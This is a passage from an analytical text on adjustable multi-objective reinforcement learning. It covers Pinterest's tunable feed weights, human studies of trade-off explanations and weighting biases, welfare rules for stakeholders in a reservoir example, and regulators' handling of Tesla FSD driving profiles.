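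Other experiments showed little or no loss of performance from adjustability. Weber and colleagues' adjustable turbine policy roughly matched methods trained for one set of weights. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025), a humanoid robot had to follow movement commands while yielding to outside forces. The researchers trained an adjustable policy and a policy with fixed equal weights, using identical networks and 10,000 rounds of training for each. The adjustable policy trained more steadily. They caution that the sizes of the rewards aren't comparable because the two policies used different weights. The experiment therefore shows that adjustability didn't prevent learning, but not whether it reduced performance.

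How much worse an adjustable policy performs than a fixed one seems to depend on the task, the tuning and the training budget. A team can measure the difference by training a few fixed policies at the settings people are most likely to use and comparing them with the adjustable one. For the reservoir, that would take perhaps three extra training runs.

### The Pinterest deployment

Few adjustable systems have been tried on real users. One that has is the home feed of Pinterest, a service where people save images called Pins to their own boards. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company lets managers adjust the balance between two kinds of engagement, saves and related-Pin impressions. The latter count how often the service shows someone a Pin in connection with another Pin. All the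 researchers work at Pinterest and evaluated their own system.

When someone opens the feed, a ranking model predicts how likely each of about 2,000 candidate Pins is to lead to various outcomes. The software multiplies the predictions by weights, adds them up and displays the Pins with the highest totals. Before this project, everyone got the same weights, which staff changed by hand after weeks or months of experiments. The weights on saves and related-Pin impressions were 91.6 and 9.1, and these two predictions made up almost 90 per cent of the total.

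The new agent chooses these two weights afresh for each request, using information about the user, their recent actions and the device. It has seven possible values for each weight, or 49 combinations. To collect training data, Pinterest used random combinations on 1.25 per cent of requests. A neural network then learned two separate value estimates for each request $s$ and combination $a$: the probability of at least one save, and the probability of at least one related-Pin impression. The agent picks the combination that maximises

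$$\alpha\, Q_{\text{impressions}}(s, a) + (1 - \alpha)\, Q_{\text{saves}}(s, a)$$

Managers control only $\alpha$. The network estimates the two values separately, so managers can change $\alpha$ in a configuration file without retraining, or return to the old fixed weights.

To show managers what each choice would do, the team tested 25 values of $\alpha$ on a further week of random data that the network hadn't seen. For each value, the team kept the requests where the random combination matched the one the agent would have picked, and averaged the results. Managers could then choose from a front of forecast changes in saves and impressions. This combines a list of outcomes with an adjustable system, much as Reymond and colleagues suggest for their network.

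Live tests of three values lasted two weeks and gave each version 1 per cent of the home feed's traffic. The table compares the forecasts with the live results, both expressed as changes from the old fixed weights.

| $\alpha$ | Saves, forecast | Saves, live | Impressions, forecast | Impressions, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
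| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

Raising $\alpha$ shifted the balance in the intended direction, increasing impressions and reducing saves. At $\alpha = 0.24$, both were higher than under the old weights, and successful sessions (visits with at least one important positive action) rose by 0.13 per cent. The forecasts for saves were fairly accurate.

The forecasts for impressions were less accurate. A manager who chose 0.21 because the forecast showed more saves and more impressions would have gained no impressions, and at 0.24 the real gain was about a quarter of the forecast. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are reliable enough to choose by, because their correlations with live results were 0.999 for saves and 0.986 for impressions. But each correlation is based on only three points, and three pairs of unrelated random numbers would reach 0.986 about 5 per cent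 of the time. A correlation is also unaffected by errors that shift or stretch all the forecasts alike, so it doesn't show whether they predict the size of a change correctly, which a manager needs to know to decide whether the change is worth making.

A second test used different values of $\alpha$ for three groups of users. "Core" users had saved something on at least four of the previous 28 days, "casual" users had been active on at least four, and "rest" covered everyone else. For casual users, every forecast had the right sign. For the rest, the forecasts for saves went badly wrong:

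| $\alpha$ for "rest" users | Saves, forecast | Saves, live |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +4.87% | +1.70% |
| 0.31 | +3.12% | −1.42% |
| 0.35 | +0.70% | −2.44% |

Two of the three forecast gains turned into losses, yet the reported correlation is 0.929. Impressions for core users were also forecast to rise, by 0.75 per cent, but fell by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.33 per cent in the live tests.

The results for core users also give a rough estimate of the noise. All three versions used the same $\alpha$, 0.28, for this group because no other value was expected to improve both objectives, so any differences between the versions should be mostly noise. Their live results for saves were −0.09, +0.36 and −0.11 per cent, a spread of 0.47 percentage points, while the spread for impressions was only 0.13 points. The missing impressions are therefore hard to attribute to chance. The reversals in saves among other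 users are several times larger than the noise for core users, although people who rarely use the service probably produce noisier figures.

One possible cause is that the network learned only whether a request led to any saves or impressions, so one save counted the same as 200. Zhou and colleagues chose this to limit the influence of extreme cases, and acknowledge that it discards information about how much people engage.

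In every live comparison where $\alpha$ differed, saves and impressions were still in the right order. Measured by rank correlation, the system's controllability would be perfect, even among the users for whom saves fell when managers expected them to rise. The right order may be enough for someone who adjusts a slider and watches the result, but a manager who picks a value from a chart of forecasts also needs the amounts to be right. At Pinterest, only the live tests could confirm the amounts.

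Zhou and colleagues also tested whether adapting the weights to each request mattered, or whether the agent had just found better weights overall. They gave everyone fixed weights equal to the agent's averages. Saves fell by 0.24 per cent and impressions rose by 0.07 per cent, whereas with the agent they rose by 0.12 and 0.21 per cent, so adapting to each request seems to help. But the agent accounts for only the immediate response to each request, and two weeks is too short to tell whether a setting that increases saves also keeps people coming back.

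## Whether people choose well when shown the trade-offs

Even a working slider gives poor results if the person using it chooses the wrong balance. To choose well, people have to understand what each policy gives up, know how much that loss matters to them, and turn that preference into a setting, and they can go wrong at any of these steps. One reservoir operator might overlook that policy B delivers less irrigation than C. Another might see the difference but not know whether one point of irrigation matters more than four points of power. A third might be sure that it does but enter a weight of 0.4 on power, which selects B.

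Choosing from a list avoids the last step, because the operator can point to C. Entering weights requires all three abilities. Understanding and translation are easier to study than whether people know their own preferences, because researchers can check them against a correct answer.

### Understanding what a policy gives up

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, tested people's understanding with a delivery robot crossing a building. The robot tries to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and stay out of private areas, and it picks the route with the lowest weighted sum of costs. To explain the choice, the software looks for an undominated alternative for each objective that improves on the chosen route by at least a set amount. It then reports what the alternative would gain and lose, and that the gain isn't worth the loss. For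 example, the robot might reject a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4.

An explanation of policy B in this style would compare it with A, which produces 2 more points of power but 5 fewer of irrigation, and with C, which produces 1 more point of irrigation but 4 fewer of power. The software can find C because it sets a limit on irrigation and doesn't allow lotteries.

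The researchers recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded seven who failed basic checks. Each participant received a list of prices for travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, such as $1 per second of travel time. They then said whether each of three routes was the best available at those prices, and how confident they were. Half of the routes were the best, and the robot had planned the other half with different priorities. The 49 people in the control group saw the route on a map and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw explanations with one to three alternatives.

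The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so people weren't right 3.8 times as often, although the paper's discussion puts it that way. The coefficients of the paper's statistical model imply these probabilities of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

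| Robot's route | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Best at the participant's prices | 68% | 89% |
| Not the best | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people did no better than chance (50%) at spotting a route that didn't suit them. They were also about as confident as when the route did suit them, at roughly 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points (interval 0.09 to 0.74). When a team hands over one finished policy, the operator is in much the same position as the control group. An operator who sees only B and its scores may approve B without realising that D would suit them better.

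The experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of simply seeing other routes. Participants could use a calculator, and those given explanations could add up the cost of each alternative. A plain list of routes and their outcomes might have helped just as much.

Showing people only some of the alternatives can also mislead them. Suppose an operator's weight on power is 0.3 and the software compares B with A and C. B is worth 5.9 to this operator, C 5.4 and A 3, so B looks like the best choice, but D, which the software doesn't show, is worth 7. If the software had required an improvement of at least 2 points in irrigation, it would have shown D instead of C. Sukkerd and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the size of the required improvement can be difficult, and leave it for work on specific applications.

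Sometimes people have to work out an agent's priorities by watching it. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this with a simulated motorway and the video game Pacman. After screening, there were 127 participants for the motorway and 159 for Pacman. They saw scenes from several agents' runs and, for each pair of objectives, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, said which one each agent put first or whether it was indifferent.

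Some participants saw still images with bar charts that split the agent's expected return into a part for each objective, a technique known as reward decomposition. The rest saw short videos without charts. The researchers also varied how they picked the scenes, either sampling at random or using HIGHLIGHTS, which selects the most important situations in much the same way as Osika and colleagues' method for grouping policies.

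The charts improved accuracy in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS made a clear difference only in Pacman, and only for people without charts. Combining HIGHLIGHTS with charts was no better overall than charts alone, but it seemed to help when an agent's priorities were close together. The table gives the share of correct answers for two such agents. One is a driver with a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and the other is a Pacman that slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills.

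| Agent | Neither | HIGHLIGHTS | Charts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast driver | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Ghost-eating Pacman | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. Even with both aids, people were right about the driver only slightly more than half the time, and they did no better than guessing for Pacman. These are the cases in which an operator would most need help, since A and D are easy to tell apart without a chart. The task also favored the charts because, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, charts of what an agent expects to earn on each objective suit a question about which objective it prefers. Participants didn't have to say how much of one objective the agent would give up for another, which an operator comparing B and C has to know.

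People who saw charts were more accurate than people who saw videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied. A team therefore can't tell whether its operators understood a display by asking them whether it was helpful.

Two papers from 2026 propose more ambitious explanations, but neither reports a test with people. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try to identify which parts of an agent's behaviour produce its balance between objectives. Their software runs a preference-conditioned policy at one setting, cuts the recordings into short segments and groups similar ones. It then trains a smaller copy of the policy on all the segments, and further copies on all but one group each. If leaving out a group raises one objective and lowers another, the behaviour in that group was probably important to the trade-off.

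In one test, a simulated two-legged robot had to balance speed against saving energy. Leaving out a group of short, slow hops raised the return for speed by 34 per cent in a smaller copy of the agent and lowered its return for saving energy by 15 per cent, so the hops had apparently been saving energy. The paper's discussion states the opposite, that the hops produced speed, which suggests that such scores are easy to misread. The smaller copies also don't match the original agent exactly, so an explanation may describe the copy better than the agent in use.

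*Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries* (Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières, 2026) lets a user ask what the agent would do if it also had to respect a further wish. The user writes the wish in a formal logic, for example "reach the treasure at some point" or "always stay away from cliffs". The software then learns several policies that satisfy the wishes to varying degrees while departing as little as possible from the current one. On a map where the treasure lay next to a cliff, it returned the original route, a route to the treasure and a safe route, but none that reached the treasure safely. A user could see from this that the two wishes conflict. A reservoir operator might find this useful, but the experiments used two small grid worlds, and operators would need help to write the formulas.

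### Knowing one's own preference

Neither experiment with human participants tested whether people know what they want. Sukkerd and colleagues assigned each participant a preference, already expressed in dollars, and Septon and colleagues asked participants about the agent's priorities. Zeng's experiments and the Pb-MORL experiments used simulated users. Pinterest's live tests measured how people responded to the feed, but not whether managers picked the value of α that best matched their priorities.

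Assigning preferences is practical because it gives each question a correct answer. Researchers can't mark an operator's own preference right or wrong in this way, but they could check whether it is consistent by asking for it in two different forms. An operator who enters a weight of 0.6 on power, which selects B, and an hour later picks C from the list has either made a mistake or changed their mind.

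A change of mind wouldn't be surprising. In their survey of decision support, Osika and colleagues cite research suggesting that preferences depend on context and that people often form them only when they have to choose. If so, an operator who has to state weights before seeing any policies may not have formed a preference yet. This favours showing people the options first, whether in a list or through comparisons. Context dependence also gives whoever designs the display some influence over the choice. For example, seeing B next to A may make an operator think about irrigation, while seeing it next to D may make them think about power.

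Choosing well is probably harder with more objectives. The same survey reports that people can consider only a limited number of dimensions at once, however well a chart presents them. But experiments on charts don't establish how well a reservoir operator could judge four real objectives. Testing that would take a study in which operators choose between trained policies for their own reservoir, then choose again later or after seeing the results.

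### Weights that ignore the range of outcomes

Decision analysis, the study of methods for making difficult choices, provides more evidence about how people turn preferences into weights. Its experiments mostly concern choices such as jobs and apartments, but they combine objectives using the same kind of weighted sum.

In a weighted sum, the correct weight for an objective depends on how much the options differ on it. Suppose officials rule out A and D because each leaves one side with nothing. The remaining options, B and C, differ by 4 points of power and 1 point of irrigation. Many decision tools rescale the scores so that, on each objective, the best remaining option gets 10 and the worst gets 0. B then scores 10 for power and 0 for irrigation, and C scores the reverse, which makes the 4 points of power look no larger than the 1 point of irrigation.

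An operator who put a weight of 0.3 on power would value B at 5.9 and C at 5.4 on the original scores. To preserve that judgement after the rescaling, the operator has to multiply each objective's weight by the range of its original scores, which gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for power and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for irrigation. Dividing both by their total gives a new weight of 0.63 on power.

| New weight on power | Utility of B | Utility of C | Choice |
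|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (unchanged) | 3.0 | 7.0 | C |
| 0.41 (a third of the way) | 4.1 | 5.9 | C |
| 0.63 (correct) | 6.3 | 3.7 | B |

People adjust the weight they give an attribute too little when its range changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested two ways of obtaining weights, and people adjusted less than the theory requires with both. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, compares studies using an index that is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none. Von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments averaged 0.34 on this index.

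The weights people give to objectives depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods. In the first, an analyst asks directly how important power and irrigation are. In the second, called swing weighting, the analyst asks how much a change from the worst to the best available power matters, compared with the same change for irrigation. In the third, the analyst asks how much of one objective a person would give up for a given gain in the other. Weights from direct questions did not respond to the range between the worst and best available outcomes. Weights from the other two methods did, but less than they should have. Monat gives Fischer's index values as 0.12 for direct questions, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions.

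Swing weighting would help the reservoir operator, who would have to compare specific amounts, 4 points of power and 1 point of irrigation, instead of deciding how important power is in general. A slider labelled only "power" and "irrigation" makes the operator judge importance directly, which is the method that gave the worst results. Engineers could improve the slider by showing how much power and irrigation each end delivers.

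Monat, by contrast, thinks people have a general sense of how important something is and are reluctant to change it, so tools should keep the scale fixed instead of expecting people to adjust. On a permanent scale from 0 to 10, the operator's weight of 0.3 would still lead to B after A and D had gone. But the operator would have to decide what counts as a 0 and a 10, and options that differ only slightly can look almost identical on a wide scale. Fischer preferred scales based on the current options partly for that reason.

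The evidence about what people mean by a weight is mixed. Monat reports that Beattie and Baron found in 1991 that weights didn't respond to the range of values available in five of their six experiments, and concluded that people may have "true" weights that don't depend on context. Goldstein's 1990 study of graduate students choosing apartments found that weights did shift as the range of rents changed. If Beattie and Baron are right, people who ignore the range may understand their priorities well but be giving a different kind of weight from the one the software requires.

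The error often makes no difference to the final choice. Monat expects it to matter most when the options are very close on an objective with a high weight. In his example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. After rescaling, the cheapest car wins easily, even though the most expensive one has better fuel economy, performance and style for only $200 more.

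### Splitting an objective into parts

Weights also depend on how finely someone divides the objectives. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives described by three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from judgements of whole options. They suggest that spelling out the parts of an objective makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

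In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) propose that these biases arise because people start by dividing the weight equally among the items in front of them, then adjust towards what they really think but stop too soon.

Suppose the reservoir operator's true weights are 0.5 on power and 0.5 on irrigation, which select B. The engineers, perhaps thinking they are only adding detail, replace irrigation with separate objectives for three farming districts, which all get the same irrigation score under any one policy. The operator now starts with a weight of 0.25 on each of four objectives. If the operator moves only halfway towards the true weights, power ends up with 0.375 and the three districts with a total of 0.625. Because the weight on power is now just below 5/13, the agent switches from B to D and power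 falls from 8 to 0, even though nobody's priorities have changed.

Asking the question in two stages would prevent the error in this case. The operator would first divide the weight between power and irrigation, then divide irrigation's share among the districts. But if the operator cared much more about power than irrigation, or the reverse, the same mechanism could keep the first-stage weights too close to equal.

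Jacobi and Hobbs tested their model on employees of an electric utility, whose work resembles the reservoir operator's. Each employee weighted the environmental and economic effects of different ways to expand the power system, once using a flat list and once using a list arranged in stages. The results supported the idea that people start from equal weights and adjust too little, so professional experience doesn't seem to remove the bias. Engineers also make errors when they design rewards, so having them choose the weights instead isn't obviously better.

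The model also produces corrected weights, but applying a standard correction to everyone would be risky. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argue that averages over large groups don't describe individuals and tend towards equal weights. For instance, if many people answered at random, the average weight on power would be about a half with two items and a quarter with four, even if nobody had started from equal weights and adjusted. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reports an experiment in which splitting an objective could raise or lower its weight. A correction that lowers the weight on every split objective would increase the error for people who had already given it too little weight.

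It would be safer to ask the operator for weights on both versions of the list and show which policy each set selects. If one set selects B and the other D, the operator can compare the two policies directly and choose one without knowing which weights were biased.

### Experts choosing between real options

Radiotherapy is useful for studying how experts choose without having to state weights. A higher dose to a tumour can expose nearby organs to more radiation. Planning software can compute a set of undominated treatment plans for a patient, and a physician can compare the doses and pick one. The physician has relevant training and a real patient to treat, unlike the online participants who judged a robot's route using trade-offs someone else had chosen.

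However, these are optimised plans, which specify the treatment in advance, whereas a learned reservoir policy responds to unpredictable rain. The reservoir's operator therefore has to judge how a policy will behave in a drought as well as whether its average scores are acceptable. If physicians chose well, that would be evidence that experts can weigh outcomes shown on a display, but much weaker evidence that operators can anticipate what a neural network will do in unusual conditions.

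A useful study would also have to measure how good the choices are. Physicians might work faster with such a display and like it better without choosing better plans, just as participants in Septon and colleagues' studies could be more accurate without feeling more confident. Researchers could ask other specialists to compare the chosen plan with its closest alternatives, without telling them which one the physician picked. The specialists might still disagree because they have different priorities, so the study would also need to record each physician's goals before showing them the plans.

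## Who should choose when several groups are affected

A physician who picks a radiotherapy plan chooses for one patient, who can agree or object, while the reservoir's operator chooses for farmers and households who may never see the list of policies. Even an operator who understands every option and knows exactly what they want could impose a large loss on other people.

### The user, the organisation or everyone affected

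Letting the user choose the balance makes most sense when the user also lives with the result. A passenger, for example, knows better than an engineer whether fast cornering makes them sick. In their 2024 overview, Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent, built by Harland and colleagues, that stores a set of policies and monitors how its user reacts to each action. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its model of what the user wants and switches to a policy that fits better. At the reservoir, such an agent would monitor the night-shift controller and learn little from their reactions about the state of the orchards.

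The organisation that runs the system usually knows more about it than any single user. It can keep the balance steady from one shift to the next, and it has the same advantages in testing and accountability as engineers who fix the balance before training. Pinterest's managers control the balance between saves and impressions for roughly these reasons. But the organisation often has a stake in the outcome. If the power company runs the dam, it has an obvious reason to choose A.

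The argument for a collective procedure is that people who may lose their water should have a say beforehand. Vamplew and colleagues say that the objectives have to cover everything any stakeholder considers relevant, and that the choice of policy has to reflect all stakeholders' interests. They doubt that one utility function written in advance would be enough, because it would probably represent the average and neglect minorities. Stakeholders could vote on a set of trained policies instead, but that takes time, and voting has well-known flaws. Another option is to give each stakeholder a separate score and combine the scores into one number for the whole group, using a rule called a welfare function.

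### Adding a lakeside town

Suppose a town on the reservoir's shore depends on its beaches for income. The power company scores each policy by its power value, the farmers score it by its irrigation value, and the town has its own scores.

| Policy | Power company | Farmers | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 3 |

If only power and irrigation count, no weights make C the best option. Including the town can change that. With weights of 0.2 on power, 0.4 on irrigation and 0.4 on the town, C scores 6.4 and A, the next best, scores 5.6. The mixture of B and D that beat C on power and irrigation would give the town only 2.2.

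The simplest welfare function adds up the scores. The generalised Gini function also uses a weighted sum, but it sorts the scores first, so that the largest weight always falls on whoever does worst:

$$\text{GGF}_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{u}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, u_i^{\uparrow}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0$$

Here $u_1^{\uparrow}$ is the lowest of the $n$ groups' scores, $u_2^{\uparrow}$ the next lowest, and so on. Nash welfare multiplies the scores and takes the $n$th root:

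$$\text{NSW}(\mathbf{u}) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Under this rule, doubling one group's score exactly offsets halving another's, and a policy that gives any group a score of zero gets zero overall. Taking the root doesn't change the ranking, so the next table gives the product without it. The Gini weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the vote, each group backs its favourite policy.

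| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19 | 15 | 18 | 13 | A |
| Plurality vote | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Nash product | 0 | 80 | 192 | 0 | C |
| Worst-off group | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | C |
| Gini | 3.7 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.9 | C |

Policy A wins under both the sum and the vote, which leaves the farmers with nothing. A more elaborate voting method wouldn't necessarily help them, because A also beats every other policy in a head-to-head majority vote.

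No rule in the table selects B or D, and neither would any other rule that treats the groups alike and prefers higher scores. Sorted from lowest to highest, C's scores are 4, 6 and 8 and B's are 2, 5 and 8, so C is at least as good at every position. A beats D in the same way. The dispute is therefore between A and C. In a move from A to C, the company loses 6 points, the town loses 1 and the farmers gain 6.

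In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) expect a fair rule to have three properties. It should rank a dominating policy above the one it dominates, give the same result regardless of which group holds which score, and give a higher result when a transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one narrows the gap between them. A plain sum has the first two properties but not the third. If the company gave the farmers one point under A, the sum would stay at 19, but the Gini score would rise from 3.7 to 4.2.

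These properties don't determine the answer, though, since Gini weights of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29 also satisfy them and favour A, by 5.87 to 5.82. At the other extreme, a weight of 1 on the lowest score gives the worst-off rule, as *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. Whoever sets the Gini weights is deciding how much the company and the town should give up for the farmers. This is the same kind of trade-off as the one between power and irrigation, and people have to make it themselves whichever welfare function they use. The groups might find it easier to agree on a rule before anyone computes the scores, when none of them knows which rule will favour it.

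Somebody also has to decide what counts as a group. If each of the three farming districts from the splitting example counted as a separate group, D would win the vote three to two and have the higher sum, 33 to C's 30. The Nash and worst-off rules would still choose C. Treating the groups equally is also open to dispute, because the farmers may hold water rights older than the dam. Vamplew and colleagues mention an extended Gini function that gives certain stakeholders priority.

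### Fair on average or fair every season

Suppose the dam ran A in half the seasons and D in the rest. The company and the farmers would each average 5 and the town 6. Based on those averages, the worst-off group gets 5, compared with 4 under C, and the Gini score is 5.1, compared with 5.0. But in every season either the company or the farmers would get nothing. If one applies the rules to each season and then averages the scores, C wins under the Gini, Nash and worst-off rules.

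Researchers disagree about which order is right. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the average welfare of individual runs. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that this can't guarantee fairness and applies the welfare function to the average returns instead. Using average returns seems right for groups that can save in good seasons and borrow in bad ones, as a power company probably can, but not for the fruit growers.

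Training an agent on these rules is also harder than training it on a sum. Fan and colleagues prove that even approximately maximising average Nash welfare is computationally intractable in general, so their method isn't guaranteed to find the best policy for every problem. Vamplew and colleagues note that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient for only a few objectives and that most studies use two to four, whereas a public decision may have dozens of stakeholders.

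### What the scores have to mean

Adding the company's 10 to the town's 9 assumes that a point is worth the same to both. If the engineers had scored power from 0 to 1 and left the other scales alone, the sum would pick C and the worst-off rule would pick B, although nothing about the dam had changed. The Nash rule would still pick C, because every product would shrink tenfold. Fan and colleagues count this as a reason to use the Nash rule.

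The Nash rule still needs a meaningful zero. Suppose the farmers have wells, so they keep some of their crop even under A, and the engineers add 4 to the farmers' score for every policy. The product for A becomes 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 and for C 4 × 10 × 8 = 320, so A wins. The result can therefore depend on whether a score of zero means no water from the dam or no harvest at all. A vote avoids this problem because nobody has to compare one group's points with another's. But it gives the town's slight preference for A, 9 against 8, as much influence as the farmers' fear of losing all their water.

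Each group may also care about more than one thing. Vamplew and colleagues propose keeping values such as power, irrigation and lake level as the objectives, giving each group its own utility function over them, and applying the welfare function to those utilities. When they wrote, they knew of no agent that did all this. The result could depend heavily on the utility functions. Suppose the farmers need electricity for their pumps and weight power at 0.2 and irrigation at 0.8. Their utility is then 2 under A and 5.6 under C. The Nash product becomes 180 for A and 179.2 for C, and the Gini scores become 4.90 and 4.88. A now scores slightly higher under both rules, but a slightly different estimate of how much the pumps matter would reverse the result.

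### Groups that misreport their interests

If the groups supply their own scores, some will have a reason to misreport them. The company's true score for C is 4. If it claims that C is worth only 1, the Nash product for C falls from 192 to 48 and the Nash rule picks B, which gives the company 8. The worst-off rule also switches to B, and the Gini rule switches to A, the company's favourite. Under the sum, the farmers can benefit by claiming that C is worth 10 to them, which raises its total to 22 and makes the rule pick C instead of A.

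In the plurality vote in this example, no single group could gain by voting against its real preference, but that isn't true of plurality votes in general. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule doesn't use chance and can produce three or more outcomes, either one voter dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Methods that infer one person's weights from comparisons don't solve this, because they treat wrong answers as random errors, while a group answering strategically gives wrong answers consistently.

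A water authority could ignore the groups' claims and use metered power, water deliveries and lake levels, which are much harder to fake. However, these measurements don't show how much a lost hectare of orchard matters to the family that owns it. Asking for evidence, such as crop records and supply contracts, would at least make exaggeration harder. Guarding against exaggeration probably matters more for dams and roads, where a few organised groups have large stakes, than for a survey of thousands of people who each have little influence.

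### Which settings to withhold

The groups could agree on what the operator must not do and leave the other choices to the operator, instead of agreeing on a single policy. For example, if no group's score may fall below 2, A and D are ruled out and the operator can choose between B and C. This also limits the benefit of lying, as long as the authority itself measures the minimum.

There are good reasons to withhold a setting whose burden falls mostly on people who have no access to the control, or one that nobody has tested. The truck policy that drove at 6 kilometres an hour on an empty motorway could be removed simply because nobody would want it. But a hard limit can block the right choice in an emergency. If a heatwave threatened the power supply to a hospital, the farmers themselves might accept a week of A. Any such limit should have a named person who can lift it and a record of when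 they did.

Tesla's driver-assistance software, sold for years as Full Self-Driving (FSD), is an example of how regulators handle such limits in practice. However it was trained, the software lets drivers choose between driving styles, and other road users share the risk.

In October 2020 Tesla introduced a "rolling stop", which let the car pass through a junction where all traffic must stop without fully stopping. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the driver had to have enabled the function in the profile settings, the car had to be moving at less than 5.6 miles per hour, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Visibility also had to be good, and the software must have detected no relevant cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby. Tesla met the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration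 (NHTSA), twice in January 2022, and decided to disable the function the day after the second meeting. The decision affected 53,822 cars.

Tesla knew of no crash or injury connected with the rolling stop, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). According to the recall report, however, the setting might increase the risk of collision, so Tesla withdrew it from everyone, including careful drivers who had chosen it knowingly. This is a strong precedent for withholding optional settings that break a clear rule meant to protect other people.

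The regulator has responded less decisively to faster driving. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* reports that in October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, which it described as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its Hurry profile. After people claimed on social media that cars in this mode were breaking speed limits, NHTSA asked Tesla for information. The agency added, in a statement that Shepardson (2025) quotes, that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle".

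NHTSA had already opened a broader investigation on 7 October, covering an estimated 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the incidents involved cars running red lights or entering lanes of oncoming traffic. The agency followed up on 3 December with a long list of questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which covered signals, signs, lane markings and warnings to the driver, but not Mad Max or any other speed profile. These records show that NHTSA looked into the profile, but they contain no demand to withdraw it, perhaps because a car that sometimes speeds is harder to call defective than one designed to skip a full stop.

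American drivers also have less control than the names of the profiles suggest. 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Tesla replaced the driver's maximum-speed setting with five profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max, that govern both speed and driving style. How each profile behaves can change with each software update. Some owners complain that Standard drives too fast, while others have seen Mad Max drive below the limit. Tesla's head of AI regards the old setting as bad design and has no plans to bring it back. Anyone who thinks users should choose because they bear the responsibility ought to object to this, since drivers still answer for the result and pay the speeding fines even though Tesla decides what each profile means.

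European regulators have gone further in limiting what drivers can select. The version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved in 2026 let drivers set a margin of up to 50 per cent above the speed limit. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the road-safety group ETSC urged EU governments to reject this and another speed function. The Swedish Transport Administration also objected. It argued that letting automated systems systematically break speed limits could undermine the law and the safety benefits of automation, as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over 'speeding'*.

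On 3 November 2026, RDW announced that it had approved a maximum margin of 10 per cent. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) calculates that this allows at most 143 kilometres an hour on a French motorway with a limit of 130, instead of a theoretical 195. The cap protects people outside the car from the most extreme choices. The margin also returns to zero whenever the car starts, so drivers have to request the extra speed on every trip and can't leave it on from the last one without thinking.

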